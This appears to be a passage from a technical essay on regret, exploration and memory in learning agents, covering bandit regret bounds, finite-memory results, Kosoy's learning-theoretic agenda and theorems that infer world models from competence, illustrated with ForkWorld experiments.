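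A Bayes-optimal agent may fail to achieve sublinear regret even where it could recover from mistakes at any time. Leike and colleagues describe a choice among many arms, one of which is known to give slightly less than the maximum reward. Suppose it gives 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. A Bayes-optimal agent with the same discounting never searches for the better arm, because it would lose more reward by searching than the discounted gain is worth. Over a million steps, it loses 10,000 units. A Thompson sampler that draws a new environment at each step finds the better arm after about 50 failures and loses nothing further. A Bayesian agent that valued all million steps equally would search too, so the premise excludes the first agent because of its discounting, not because it lacks a model or a planner.

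### Two arms and 1,000 steps

Now suppose that on each visit to the junction, the better room contains a battery with probability 0.6 and the worse room with probability 0.4. The robot sees only the room it enters and doesn't know which is better. This is a *two-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, with each room as an arm. Choosing the worse arm yields 0.2 fewer batteries on average.

| Policy over 1,000 visits | Regret if left is better | Regret if right is better |
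|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 200 |
| Toss a coin at every visit | 100 | 100 |
| Go left once, stay with left if the battery was there, otherwise go right from then on | 80 | 80 |
| Try each door 200 times, then commit to the one with more batteries | at most 42 | at most 42 |
| Keep a running count of the evidence and always take the favoured door | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The door-trying robot lost at most one unit when the battery's place was certain, but now it commits to a door after a single unreliable result. If it instead tries each door 200 times, it loses 200 × 0.2 = 40 during the trials and may still commit to the wrong door. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent results is likely to stray from its expected value. For the 200 differences between paired trials, it gives a probability of at most e⁻⁴, or 0.018, that the robot chooses the wrong door. This adds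 at most 0.018 × 600 × 0.2 = 2.2 to the expected loss.

A fixed number of trials isn't enough for sublinear regret. After 200 trials of each door, the probability of a wrong choice is small but no longer changes, so the expected loss keeps growing in proportion to the length of the run. The number of trials has to grow with the length of the run, though only slowly. If we treat all the results as independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a wrong choice after k trials of each door to e^(−0.04k). For a run of n visits, setting k = 25 ln n makes this bound 1/n, and total regret is at most 5 ln n + 0.2. For 1,000 visits, that means 173 trials of each door and a loss of at most about 35. For a million visits, it means 346 trials of each door and a loss of at most about 69.

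A robot that doesn't know how long it will run can use a rule that Herbert Robbins proposed in 1952. The robot reserves some visits for each door, spaced increasingly far apart, and otherwise takes the door with the better average so far. If it reserved about √n of its first n visits for each door, it would have to visit the worse door about 1,000 times in a million visits.

The policy in the last row has no trial period. It adds one to its count for a battery on the left or an empty room on the right, and subtracts one for the opposite results. If left is better, the count goes up with probability 0.6 whichever door the robot takes, so the robot learns equally fast from either door. On average it makes 12.5 wrong choices in its entire life, including half of the choices it makes by coin toss when the count is zero.

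This works because the robot knows that the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but not which is which. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) prove a more general result for a player who knows the higher mean and the gap Δ between the two. Their algorithm's regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, no matter how long it runs. Here Δ is 0.2, so the bound is 80.2.

A policy that ignores its results cannot come close, because its two regrets add up to 0.2n. The premise therefore excludes preset routines as well as memoryless policies, unless a sign shows which door is better.

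### How often a policy must return to the worse arm

If the two probabilities can be any numbers between 0 and 1, the robot can never be sure that it has tried the other door often enough. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out the least exploration this requires. They consider policies whose regret, for every fixed combination of means, grows more slowly than n^a for every a > 0. The usual name for such a policy is *uniformly good*. If p is the worse arm's mean and q the better arm's, the expected number of times N that a uniformly good policy chooses the worse arm satisfies

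lim inf N/ln n ≥ 1/I(p, q), where I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

I(p, q) is the *relative entropy*, which measures how much evidence each result from the worse room provides, on average, that its mean is p and not q. For 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.081. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.9/0.081, or about 85 visits to the worse room, which add up to 17 units of regret. At n = 1,000,000, it gives about 170 visits.

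The proof uses a second world in which the apparently worse door is slightly better than the other. After k visits to that door, the robot's results are typically about e^(0.081k) times as likely in the first world as in the second. If the robot usually gives up on the door after 40 visits, this ratio is only about 26, so the same discouraging results would occur in roughly one in 26 runs of the second world, and the robot would abandon the best door there. Its expected loss would then grow in proportion to n, so its policy would not be uniformly good. Limiting this error to about one run in 1,000 takes about 85 visits.

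We can use the formula only as a guide for long runs. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *The True Shape of Regret in Bandit problems*, plot it beside the actual regret of Thompson sampling on six arms with success probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05. For those arms, the formula gives a regret of about 112 after 1,000 steps, but even a player who chose the worst arm every time would have a regret of only 45.

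The logarithmic bound also applies only to uniformly good policies, which meet a stricter condition than sublinear regret. A policy whose regret grows like √n satisfies the premise of sublinear regret but is not uniformly good, so Lai and Robbins's bound doesn't apply to it. Sublinear regret still rules out permanently abandoning an option that might be the best. Suppose a robot never returns to the right-hand door after finding ten empty rooms in a row there. If that door has a battery 80% of the time and the left one 60%, ten empty rooms in a row have probability 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million. The expected loss per visit therefore never falls below a tiny positive amount, and regret is linear. When the means can take any values, the premise thus requires exploration to continue forever but sets no minimum rate.

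Lai and Robbins also constructed policies that reach their bound. Such a policy regularly compares the current leader's average with an optimistic estimate for another arm, and tries that arm if the estimate is at least as high. The less the policy has tried an arm, the higher its estimate. The policy needs a record of averages and counts, but it does not need to predict how an action affects the next situation, because actions in a bandit have no such effect.

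### How much a policy must remember

A policy with sublinear regret has to use its results, so it must store something about them. *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (Cover and Hellman, 1970) gives the best performance a player can achieve with m memory states. The player chooses an arm based only on the current state, and the next state depends on the current state, the chosen arm and the result. These rules can involve chance but can't change over time. The player knows the two probability distributions but not which arm has which, and both assignments are equally likely.

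Let L be the largest factor by which a single result can favour one order over the other. Cover and Hellman prove that the best possible long-run share of choices that go to the better arm is

L^(m−1)/(L^(m−1) + 1).

A battery in the left room is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if left is better, and no other result is more informative, so L is 1.5.

| Memory states | Best share of visits to the better room | Long-run loss per 1,000 visits |
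|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.600 | 80 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.9995 | 0.09 |

With two states, the rule "stay after a battery, switch after an empty room" already achieves the best share. In general, machines can come as close as we like to the limit without reaching it.

The share is below 1 for every finite m. Any system with a fixed number of states and fixed rules therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds, and so in any class that contains both. To have sublinear regret in such a class, a system needs an unlimited number of states. No physical computer has that, so none satisfies the premise exactly. A usable premise would have to limit regret over a finite run, for example to at most 69 in a million visits.

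It matters here that the rules don't change over time and that results are noisy. Cover had already shown that four states are enough for a share of 1 if the rules may depend on the number of the visit, even when the player doesn't know the two probabilities. But as *Binary Hypothesis Testing with Deterministic Finite-Memory Decision Rules* (2020) points out, a machine whose rules change over time needs unlimited memory to implement, so the clock replaces the missing states. Without noise, as in the original junction, where the battery's place is certain, one result settles the question and two states give a regret of at most one. If results follow two normal distributions, an extreme result can favour one order by any factor, and two states can bring the share as close to 1 as we like.

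The theorem also doesn't require much memory. Fifteen states, which take less than four bits, are enough to keep the average loss below 0.001 per visit. The robot with the running count needs more memory as its life goes on, but its count is typically around 200 after 1,000 visits, which takes 8 bits, and 200,000 after a million, which takes 18. However, memory can be the main obstacle when the two coins are very similar. Cover and Hellman calculate that for coins with a 0.5 and a 0.501 chance of heads, even 500 states allow a share of only about 0.73.

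Their near-optimal machine arranges its states in a chain. In our example, it moves one place up after finding a battery on the left, moves one place down after finding one on the right, and ignores empty rooms. In the middle of the chain it tries both doors equally often. At either end it nearly always takes the door the evidence favours, and tries the other with a tiny probability δ. Performance improves as δ shrinks towards zero but becomes much worse if δ is exactly zero, because the machine then can't leave an end it reached by bad luck. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) traces the construction to the simpler problem of deciding between two hypotheses with a fixed memory. A later design, in *How memory architecture affects learning in a simple POMDP* (2021), arranges the states in two columns and is nearly optimal, in that no policy with one bit less memory can do better.

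The position in the chain carries information about which world the robot is in, so the machine has a model of its environment in a thin sense, but it has no planner. Cover and Hellman had expected a conflict between gathering evidence and using it, and were surprised that all the states could serve as evidence counters while the robot still chose well. They remark that optimal learning with finite memory is quite far from human intuition and practice.

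Bandits are the easiest case for such a machine because its choices never affect its later options. In a process with many states, an action's benefit may come only much later, so sublinear regret requires the system to behave as if it took later consequences into account. Some learning methods do this without planning, since they never predict the next state.

### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

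The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy makes learning central to a theory of agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) describes an intelligent agent as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans towards particular goals. For Kosoy, building models means "starting from a state of ignorance and updating on observations". A later review says the article is still the best overview of the agenda.

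Kosoy begins with a limitation of AIXI, which is optimal on average over its prior but has no guarantee for any particular environment. Statisticians usually demand a *frequentist guarantee*, meaning that an algorithm approaches optimal performance for every data source that meets the stated assumptions. In reinforcement learning, this guarantee is most often a regret bound. Kosoy wants such guarantees for agents in general and identifies three obstacles.

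The first problem is traps, which Kosoy considers worse when an agent deals with other agents, because those agents have memories. If nothing can erase those memories, the environment is irreversible by design. If the agent can erase them, conventional learning theory fails in other ways.

Even without traps, learning can take very long. Suppose a terminal gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has entered the right password of 20 binary digits, and returns to the start after each wrong attempt. The agent can always try again, and the environment has a short description, since the password adds only 20 bits. But there are about a million passwords, so the agent needs about ten million steps on average to find the right one. Regret is still sublinear, because the search does end, but it can exceed any bound that grows only modestly with the length of the description and the time needed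 to get from one state to another. Kosoy proposes to separate what an agent could learn by finding structure from what is random, like the password, and to penalize the agent only for failing to learn the former.

The last obstacle is that the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses, because a realistic agent can't simulate a world that contains other agents as complex as itself. One remedy is to accept a regret of

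o(T) + d × T,

where T is the length of the run, o(T) is any amount that grows more slowly than T, and d is the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis. An agent whose best hypothesis is wrong by 0.01 may then lose up to 0.01 per step forever. Infra-Bayesian agents are another approach to the same problem.

Kosoy doesn't regard the exclusion of traps as a final answer, and proposes several ways to allow them:

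- An agent could run arbitrary programs and learn from their outputs. If this is harmless, it can learn how to compute good plans before it takes an irreversible step in the outside world.
- We could measure how much of the possible improvement over some baseline policy an agent achieves, judged by its prior. This replaces sublinear regret with near-optimal planning under uncertainty.
- An agent could start with actions that it has reason to consider safe and extend this set as it learns.
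- We could divide the environment into a background that the agent can't affect and a foreground that it can. The background may change irreversibly or have infinitely many states, and regret would depend only on how easily the agent can move around in the foreground.

The last proposal suits the agent-structure problem well, because recoverability seems unrealistic mainly when we apply it to the whole world. A robot can't undo the passing of a season, but this doesn't add to its regret, because the best policy can't undo it either.

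Kosoy treats a regret bound as a standard that a good agent should meet, not as evidence from which to infer the parts of an unknown system. Recognizing agents is a separate problem in the agenda. For that problem, Kosoy starts from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores a policy by its expected utility over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. To use this measure, we have to choose a utility function in advance. If we try to infer one from the policy instead, we can always pick a function that rewards doing exactly what the policy does, which makes the policy optimal by definition.

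Kosoy's own proposed measure, ADAM, uses program complexity to avoid this. One reader objected that ADAM may give some very agentic programs a low score, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be very short. Kosoy agreed that the point was important, and expects a realistic version to account for how much computation a program needs as well as its length.

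## Competence when the domain is hidden: what memory must hold

Cover and Hellman's theorem limits how well a system can perform with a given number of memory states, but it doesn't determine what a memory must represent in other problems. To study that, suppose instead that a system with fixed weights performs well in several domains without being told which one it is in. It has to identify the domain from its own experience, so it must carry information about the domain from one decision to the next. We can then ask what its memory has to contain.

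### Storing evidence before the task is known

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) argues that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved only in their 1970 paper that a regulator with the best possible results and no unnecessary randomness behaves *as if* it worked out the state of the system and then chose its output from that state. Their proof also gives the regulator the state as its input, so a regulator that copied its input straight to its output would count as a model.

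Wentworth's repair splits the input into two rounds. The regulator first receives evidence X about the state S and keeps only a memory M of it. A second input Y then arrives and determines which task, or "game", the regulator faces. The regulator must then choose its output using only M and Y.

Suppose our robot receives evidence that puts the probability that the battery is on the left at 0.6, while other evidence would have put it at 0.9. If the only possible task is to pick a door, the robot goes left in both cases and has no reason to remember which evidence it received. But if Y may instead offer a choice between opening the left door and a sure reward of 0.75, the robot should take the sure reward at 0.6 and open the door at 0.9, so its memory must distinguish the two cases.

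Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, for any two different *posteriors* (probabilities for S given the evidence), the best response differs in at least one task. With such a set, the smallest memory that still allows optimal choices stores exactly the posterior, in some encoding. The proof has two halves:

- If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, the best response to every Y is the same after both. A memory that keeps them apart stores more than it needs.
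- If they lead to different posteriors, some Y calls for different responses. A memory that merges them cannot be optimal.

The first half assumes, for simplicity, a single optimal strategy. It also assumes that storing less is better. Without that second assumption, the memory must still distinguish different posteriors, but it could do so by storing all the evidence, and few people would call that record a model. The second half requires exact optimality, so the theorem doesn't cover a slightly suboptimal regulator. The regulator also receives its evidence without doing anything to obtain it.

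### A state where two domains require different actions

Yamin and colleagues study a system that acts over many steps and may lose a little. The domain σ stays fixed during a run, and the system observes its current state and its goal ψ, but not σ. Its memory at step t is M_t = f(h_t), where h_t is the history and f can be any function. A *policy head* then turns the memory and the goal into probabilities of actions:

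π(a | h_t; ψ) = π_M(a | M_t, ψ).

Two histories that leave the same memory therefore lead to the same action probabilities, even if they come from different domains.

Not every difference between domains has to leave a trace in memory. If the same actions are nearly optimal in both domains for every goal, the system can ignore the difference. Even if the sets of nearly optimal actions differ, they may overlap, and one shared action may then do for both. The theorem therefore concerns pairs of domains, σ and τ, with a *shared bottleneck*, which is a state s† that meets two conditions for some goal:

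- In each domain, every policy whose value is close enough to the maximum is in s† at a particular step (t_σ or t_τ) with probability at least ρ.
- In each domain, some set of actions at s† is better than all other actions by at least g, assuming the best possible play afterwards. The two domains' sets have no action in common.

The competence premise is that, in every domain and for every goal, the policy's expected discounted reward falls short of the best achievable *in that domain* by at most ε. The conclusion is about two probability distributions over memory, one for the system at the bottleneck in σ and one for the system at the bottleneck in τ. Their *total variation distance* (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With discount factor γ,

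TV ≥ 1 − η_σ − η_τ, where η_σ = ε/(ρ γ^(t_σ) g) and η_τ = ε/(ρ γ^(t_τ) g).

The proof converts a limit on lost reward into a limit on wrong actions, and then into a difference between memories.

1. Let w be the probability that the system, at the bottleneck in σ, takes an action outside the good set. Compare it with a policy that acts identically until then, takes a good action at the bottleneck, and plays as well as possible afterwards.
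2. The comparison policy gains at least gw at the bottleneck. The system gets there with probability at least ρ, and discounting multiplies the gain by γ^(t_σ), so the system's total loss is at least ρ γ^(t_σ) g w.
3. That loss is at most ε, so w is at most η_σ. In σ, the system therefore takes an action from σ's good set with probability at least 1 − η_σ.
4. By the same argument, it takes an action from τ's good set in τ with probability at least 1 − η_τ. The sets don't overlap, so in τ it takes an action from σ's set with probability at most η_τ.
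5. The policy head is the same in both domains, so only a difference in memory can explain the difference between these probabilities. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't differ between two distributions by more than their total variation distance, which gives the bound.

Suppose every nearly optimal policy is certain to reach the bottleneck at step 10, the discount factor is 0.99, the gap g is 0.5 and the loss ε is 0.05. Since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, both η_σ and η_τ equal 0.05/(0.904 × 0.5), or about 0.11. The distance is then at least about 0.78. If the two domains are equally likely, an observer reading the memory at that moment could guess the domain correctly at least 89% of the time. The bound weakens for later bottlenecks because discounting reduces the loss from mistakes there. At step 100, the same ε guarantees a distance of only about 0.45.

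### From one distinction to the dynamics

A memory needs only one bit to separate two domains. Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem, about recovering the dynamics, under an extra assumption.

The assumption concerns *probe goals*. A test gives each possible next state a score between −1 and 1, and a probe goal is a goal for which the optimal value of an action equals the expected score of the state it leads to. Memory is *value-sufficient* if some function of it predicts these values to within ε_v for every action and probe goal, after every history that can occur in any domain. If memory is value-sufficient, some decoder maps the memory and an action to a distribution over next states whose expected score on every test is within 2(ε_v + ε_s) of the true one, where ε_s is the error from tests that the probe goals match only approximately.

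The proof starts with two histories that leave the same memory. They lead to the same predicted values, so the true values after them differ by at most 2ε_v. The decoder can therefore choose one history for each memory state and return the true dynamics after that history. If small errors in the dynamics cause only small planning errors, then planning with the decoded dynamics also gives nearly correct values for the original goals.

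Value-sufficiency is not a competence premise, because it is a condition on the memory rather than on behaviour. Assuming value-sufficiency also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the values of the probe goals are facts about the next state, and a memory that predicts them already contains the dynamics in another form. Only the first of the two theorems lets us infer something about memory from performance.

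### ForkWorld

Yamin and colleagues tested both theorems in ForkWorld, a small grid with a four-cell corridor that ends at a fork. An upper and a lower arm, each three cells long, lead from the fork to two endpoints, one of which is the goal. In the normal domain, the action "up" moves the agent up and "down" moves it down. In the swapped domain, these effects are reversed. The agent observes its position and its goal. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct endpoint, loses 0.01 for each step, and has 50 steps.

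They trained six kinds of network for 5,000 episodes each, using eight random seeds for each kind. After training, they recorded each network's activations whenever it was at the fork and fitted a simple linear classifier to predict the domain from them.

| Network | What it receives | Success rate | Accuracy of domain guess, later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Position and goal | 0.19 | 0.50 |
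| Window | Last three observations and the two actions between them | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent | Observations, one at a time | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, with actions | Observations and previous actions, one at a time | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Memoryless, with label | Position, goal and domain | 1.00 | not reported |
| Recurrent, with label | Observations, previous actions and domain | 0.78 | not reported |

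On the first visit to the fork, the classifier's accuracy was 0.48, no better than chance, for all four networks without a label, because nothing in the corridor depends on the domain. Once a network with any form of memory had entered an arm and come back, the classifier could identify the domain almost perfectly from its activations. The three-step window is just long enough for this, since it covers leaving the fork, seeing the result and returning.

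The success rates are of limited use because each is based on only 32 outcomes, from eight seeds and four combinations of goal and domain. The grid is deterministic and the trained networks made no random choices, so each network either always succeeded or always failed with a given combination. The window network succeeded in 28 outcomes and the recurrent network with actions in 25, too small a difference to rank them. The recurrent network that received the label also succeeded in only 25, so the recurrent networks' failures probably came from training and not from the hidden domain.

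The memoryless network's 0.19 needs a separate explanation, because a network that always entered the same arm would reach 0.50. Yamin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to contradictory training signals at the fork, so that the network stalled there or went back into the corridor until time ran out.

### The cost of finding out

A system's first visit to a domain causes a problem for the theorems. The first theorem's premise compares the system with the best policy for its domain, and that policy is chosen with the domain already known. A system that has to explore will do worse than that policy, however well it explores.

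In ForkWorld, with the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a policy that knows the domain needs six steps and has a value of 0.892. An agent that doesn't know the domain and always tries the same arm first loses nothing in the domain where that arm is right. In the other domain, it notices its mistake after one step and turns back, so it needs eight steps and has a value of 0.855, a loss of 0.038. If it chooses its first arm by tossing a coin, it loses 0.019 on average in each domain, and no policy without a domain label can lose less than that in both.

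The theorem requires a smaller loss. The best policy in either domain passes through the fork exactly once, at step 3, so the bottleneck can only be at that step. The gap g is only 0.0195, because an agent can wait one step at the fork and still choose the right arm. The bound is informative only if ε is below half of ρ × 0.97 × 0.0195, a threshold of at most 0.0095. No agent in ForkWorld can achieve an ε that small without a label.

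The same conclusion follows without the arithmetic. At step 3, the history has the same distribution in both domains, so the memory does too, and the distance between the two memory distributions is zero. The theorem requires a nonzero distance for any agent that meets the premise, so no agent can meet it here. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.5, a system that reached the bottleneck without evidence would lose at least 0.226 in one of the domains, so it could not have kept its loss to 0.05.

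The separation that Yamin and colleagues found on later visits is therefore not a case of their theorem, although they present it as one. It is good evidence that trained networks keep the domain in memory once they know it. But the theorem applies only where an agent following the best policy for each domain would come across evidence of the domain anyway, before reaching the bottleneck, so it does not cover deliberate exploration to find that evidence. Suppose a sign in ForkWorld's corridor named the domain and could not be seen from the fork. An agent could read it in passing and lose nothing, and the theorem would then imply that an agent with a small enough loss remembers the sign.

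The second theorem has the same difficulty, because value-sufficiency must hold after *every* history that can occur, including the first arrival at the fork. If a test scores 1 for the cell above the fork and −1 for the cell below, the correct value of "up" is 1 in the normal domain and −1 in the swapped one, even though the histories are identical. Any prediction is therefore wrong by at least 1 in one of the domains, and always predicting 0 is never wrong by more than 1. The theorem guarantees only that the decoder's error is at most 2, which is the largest error possible.

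The same limit affects the experiment on decoding dynamics, in which the researchers trained a second network to predict the next cell from the agent's activations and action. An agent that tries one arm and turns back if necessary visits the fork 1.5 times per episode on average. On the first visit, the result of its move is a coin toss, so even with perfect memory the error rate at the fork is about 0.33. The window network's error rate was 0.33. The recurrent networks had lower rates, 0.17 and 0.28, but an agent can get below 0.33 only by spending more time at the fork than it needs, so the lower rates aren't evidence of better memory.

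We can keep the reasoning of the first theorem and allow for exploration by counting regret over many visits. At the original unmarked junction, let R_A and R_B be a policy's total regrets over T visits in the two domains. Regret there is the expected number of wrong doors. On each visit, the probability of going left can differ between the domains by no more than the distance between the two memory distributions. Adding up over all the visits gives

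average distance ≥ 1 − (R_A + R_B)/T.

The robot that tries the left door and then keeps to the door with the battery has a regret of 0 in one domain and 1 in the other. Over 100 visits, the average distance must therefore be at least 0.99. It is exactly 0.99, because the memory is the same in both domains on the first visit and different on the other 99. If regret is sublinear in both domains, the average distance goes to 1 as the number of visits grows. Sublinear regret is a better premise here than a small discounted loss, because an agent that has to explore can satisfy it.

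### Predictions as bets

Nayebi handles the performance lost to exploration differently, by comparing a system only with the best it could do *given the same history*. A system that has no evidence yet is therefore not penalized for its ignorance.

The premise concerns bets about future observations. A *test* consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may or may not follow, such as "go left, and find a battery". Let p be the probability of the event after history h if someone carries out those actions. The system bets for or against the event, and the actions then take place whichever way it bets. The best possible chance of winning is the larger of p and 1 − p. If m = |p − ½| is the *margin*, that chance is ½ + m. Nayebi defines the regret δ as the proportion of this chance that the system gives up. If it makes the worse bet with probability w,

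δ = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

The formula holds because the worse bet lowers the chance of winning from ½ + m to ½ − m. For an event with probability 0.8, δ is 0.75w, so regret rises quickly with wrong bets. For an event with probability 0.55, δ is only 0.18w, and for a fair coin it is zero however the system bets. On the first visit to the fork, if the domains are equally likely, "go up, and arrive in the upper arm" has probability ½, so regret must be zero.

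Earlier theorems about world models required competence at every goal, but Nayebi's theorem requires low regret only on average, over some distribution of histories and tests. It also allows the system to choose at random. For a minimum margin γ, let c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), which is the regret from making the worse bet with certainty at exactly that margin. If average regret is 0.05 and half of all the tests have a margin of at least 0.3, the system makes the worse bet on those tests with probability at most 0.05/(0.5 × 0.75), or about 0.13. Low average regret can also result from tests that are too easy. A system that always bets on the event has low regret if the event nearly always happens, so the distribution must contain enough tests where the event is clearly likely and enough where it is clearly unlikely.

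The memory bound in Nayebi's Theorem 5 concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Draw such a pair and a test at random. Let q be the probability that the memory is the same after both histories *and* the event has probability at least ½ + γ after one of them and at most ½ − γ after the other. Then

average regret ≥ q × c(γ)/2.

If two histories leave the system with the same memory, it must bet for the event with the same probability after both. When the histories call for opposite bets, its chances of making the worse bet therefore add up to 1 and average one half. Let q be the share of draws in which histories with clearly opposite answers to a test leave the same memory. With a margin of 0.3 and an average regret of 0.05, q can be at most 0.1/0.75, or about 13%.

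*Regret Is Weighted Forgetting* (Bennett, 2026) replaces this bound with an exact value, the lowest average regret that any policy with a given memory can achieve on a finite set of histories and tests. To calculate it, we delete history-test pairs until, for each test, the remaining histories that share a memory agree on the best bet. We weight each pair by its margin and choose the deletions with the smallest total weight. Suppose a memory merges two equally likely histories, and an event has probability 0.8 after one and 0.3 after the other. The best policy always bets for the event, and its average regret is 0.29. If a system with this memory has more regret than that, the excess comes from its policy, not its memory.

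Nayebi's premise also has a limitation, because it doesn't require the system to look for evidence. The evaluator chooses the histories, and the system doesn't choose the actions that follow its bet, so a forecaster that never acts could satisfy the premise perfectly. Nayebi replies that the bet represents committing to one of two plans before acting, which any agent can do. That is reasonable in a proof about what a memory must contain, but it means that the theorem doesn't support inferring that a planner exists. The probabilities also depend on how likely each domain was at the start, so the standard of comparison is relative to a prior.

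### Yes-or-no bets and thresholds

A system that always makes the better bet may know very little about the probabilities. Nayebi proves this with an environment that has four hidden states. The system first sees nothing informative, then sees either 0 forever or 1 forever, whatever it does. Suppose the all-zero sequence has probability 0.6 in one version of the environment and 0.9 in another. In both versions, the best policy at the start is to bet for any event that includes that sequence and against every other event. A system following this policy would answer every possible test the same way in both versions, so nobody could tell from its answers which probability applied.

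The remedy is to ask about the same event at several thresholds, like the sure reward of 0.75 in the example for Wentworth's theorem. The system now chooses between a bet on the event and a lottery ticket that wins with probability λ. With K thresholds spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the estimate of p is the average probability with which the system prefers the event. If p is 0.73 and the thresholds are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, an optimal system prefers the event at the lowest seven, and the estimate is 0.7. Nayebi proves that

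average squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1/(4K²).

With ten thresholds, the typical error is at most 0.05 if there is no regret and at most 0.15 if the average regret is 0.01. With only one threshold, the bound is no better than the one for always guessing one half.

An observer who has all these estimates knows what the system predicts after a given history, but not how its predictions should change after the next observation. Nayebi can also recover this update rule if it is linear, meaning that a fixed matrix for each action and observation turns the current predictions for a set of basic tests into the predictions for longer ones. The proof then needs very low regret. With ten basic tests, four actions and ten possible observations, average regret must be below about 0.00003 even in favourable cases. Nayebi expects the method to suit restricted settings that an evaluator can reset,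 and recommends using only the threshold bets in open-ended ones.

These bets partly answer the question Cifuentes left open about agents competent only at goals about their observations. We can recover the probabilities of observations from competence at threshold bets. But two worlds with different hidden dynamics may have all the same observation probabilities, in which case no such bet could distinguish them.

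Even full observation may not reveal what a different action would have done on a particular occasion. Nayebi also proves a version of the fixed-environment theorem with average regret and random choices, and points out that it recovers what each action would do but not this counterfactual. Suppose a hidden fair coin determines the next state. In one world the choice of action makes no difference, while in another the second action reverses the coin's effect. In both worlds, each action leads to each state half the time. But if the first action has just led to state 1, the second action would also have led there in the first world, and would have led to state 0 in the other.

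### How much structure the tests can force

Nayebi draws three further conclusions from the memory bound, and their names promise more than the mathematics delivers.

If the tests fall into separate blocks, such as tests about doors and tests about batteries, a system with vanishing regret must keep the distinctions relevant to each block. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity". But the system doesn't need a separate part for each block, since a single tangled set of activations could carry all the distinctions.

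If the right bet depends on a hidden condition that changes which outcomes are likely, memory has to track that condition. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions and bodily drives, which influence many decisions at once, and specifies that the comparison is about organisation, not feeling. But a single bit of memory would satisfy the corollary, so the resemblance to an emotion depends on what else the system does with that bit.

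Two systems with vanishing regret on the same tests must have the same memory up to a relabelling of its states, provided neither stores any distinction the tests don't require. This condition corresponds to Wentworth's minimal-storage requirement and is just as important. A network with spare capacity need not meet it. The shared memory can also be much coarser than a posterior, because it only has to record which bets are clearly good, clearly bad or too close to matter. Wentworth obtains the full posterior by assuming that the later tasks are rich enough to distinguish any two posteriors.

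### Memory outside the system

All these theorems treat memory as any function of the history, without specifying where the system keeps it. The window network in ForkWorld has no recurrent state, but a buffer holds the last few observations and actions and feeds them to the network as one large input. The system has an internal state that changes with experience if we count the buffer as part of it, but is a fixed map from inputs to actions if we count only the network.

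The environment can also store the information. Suppose the robot marks the door to the empty room with chalk. The junction then looks different on the next visit, and a memoryless rule, "avoid the marked door", is enough. This doesn't contradict the theorem about bottlenecks, because a marked junction and an unmarked one are different states, but it means an agent can perform well in a hidden domain without internal memory.

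Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) formalize such marks in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier, as a folded page corner guarantees that the reader has previously seen the page unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next observation. In their experiments, learning agents searched a 13 × 13 grid for a goal, with or without a visible trail along the shortest route. An agent with 16 adjustable weights per action and a visible trail collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no trail. Because they measure capacity by the number of weights, this experiment tests how large a learner has to be, and only indirectly how much it must remember during a run.

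ForkWorld contains a less obvious record of this kind. Yamin and colleagues write that no memoryless agent can succeed more than half the time. That is true of rules without randomness, but a randomised rule can do better. Suppose the goal is the upper endpoint, and the agent follows these instructions:

- At the fork, choose "up" with probability 0.8 and "down" with probability 0.2.
- In the upper arm, choose "up" or "down" by tossing a coin.
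- In the first cell of the lower arm, choose "down". In the second, choose "up".

In the swapped domain, "up" usually takes the agent from the fork into the lower arm, and "down" then brings it back. It repeats this until it happens to choose "down" at the fork, which takes it into the upper arm. Within the 50 steps, it succeeds with probability 0.78 in the swapped domain and 0.57 in the normal one, or 0.67 on average. With no time limit, and a probability of 0.01 in place of 0.2, it would succeed with probability 1 in the swapped domain and 0.97 in the normal one. The rule works because the agent's position is evidence of which domain it is in, since an agent that usually chooses "up" but is in the lower arm is probably in the swapped domain. The method is slow, so its discounted reward is well below that of an agent with memory.

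If the environment keeps no such record, a system that performs well in hidden domains must be in different internal states after different experiences, and those states must carry the distinctions its good decisions depend on. An observer can then look for these distinctions in the system's activations while it runs, as Yamin and colleagues did, instead of reconstructing them from its answers to thousands of goals. Good performance in labelled domains does not support the same inference. The table-driven system that met the goal premise made the same choice after any number of failures, because its table never changed.

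There may be very few such states, though. In ForkWorld three are enough: domain unknown, normal and swapped. The grid has ten cells and two goals, so a table with 60 rows can list an action for every combination of cell, goal and memory state. A robot that used this table would try an arm, discover the domain, remember it and reach the right endpoint every time, without comparing plans.

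## Bayes-optimal behaviour produced by meta-learning

The 60-row table for ForkWorld is a fixed rule that learns, and we can write it by hand only because ForkWorld is tiny. For larger problems, we can calculate such a rule from a prior over the domains or use *meta-learning*, which means training a system with memory on many tasks until it learns new ones quickly. In theory, both methods produce the same policy under certain conditions, and researchers have looked inside trained networks to see how far this holds.

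### Planning with beliefs as part of the state

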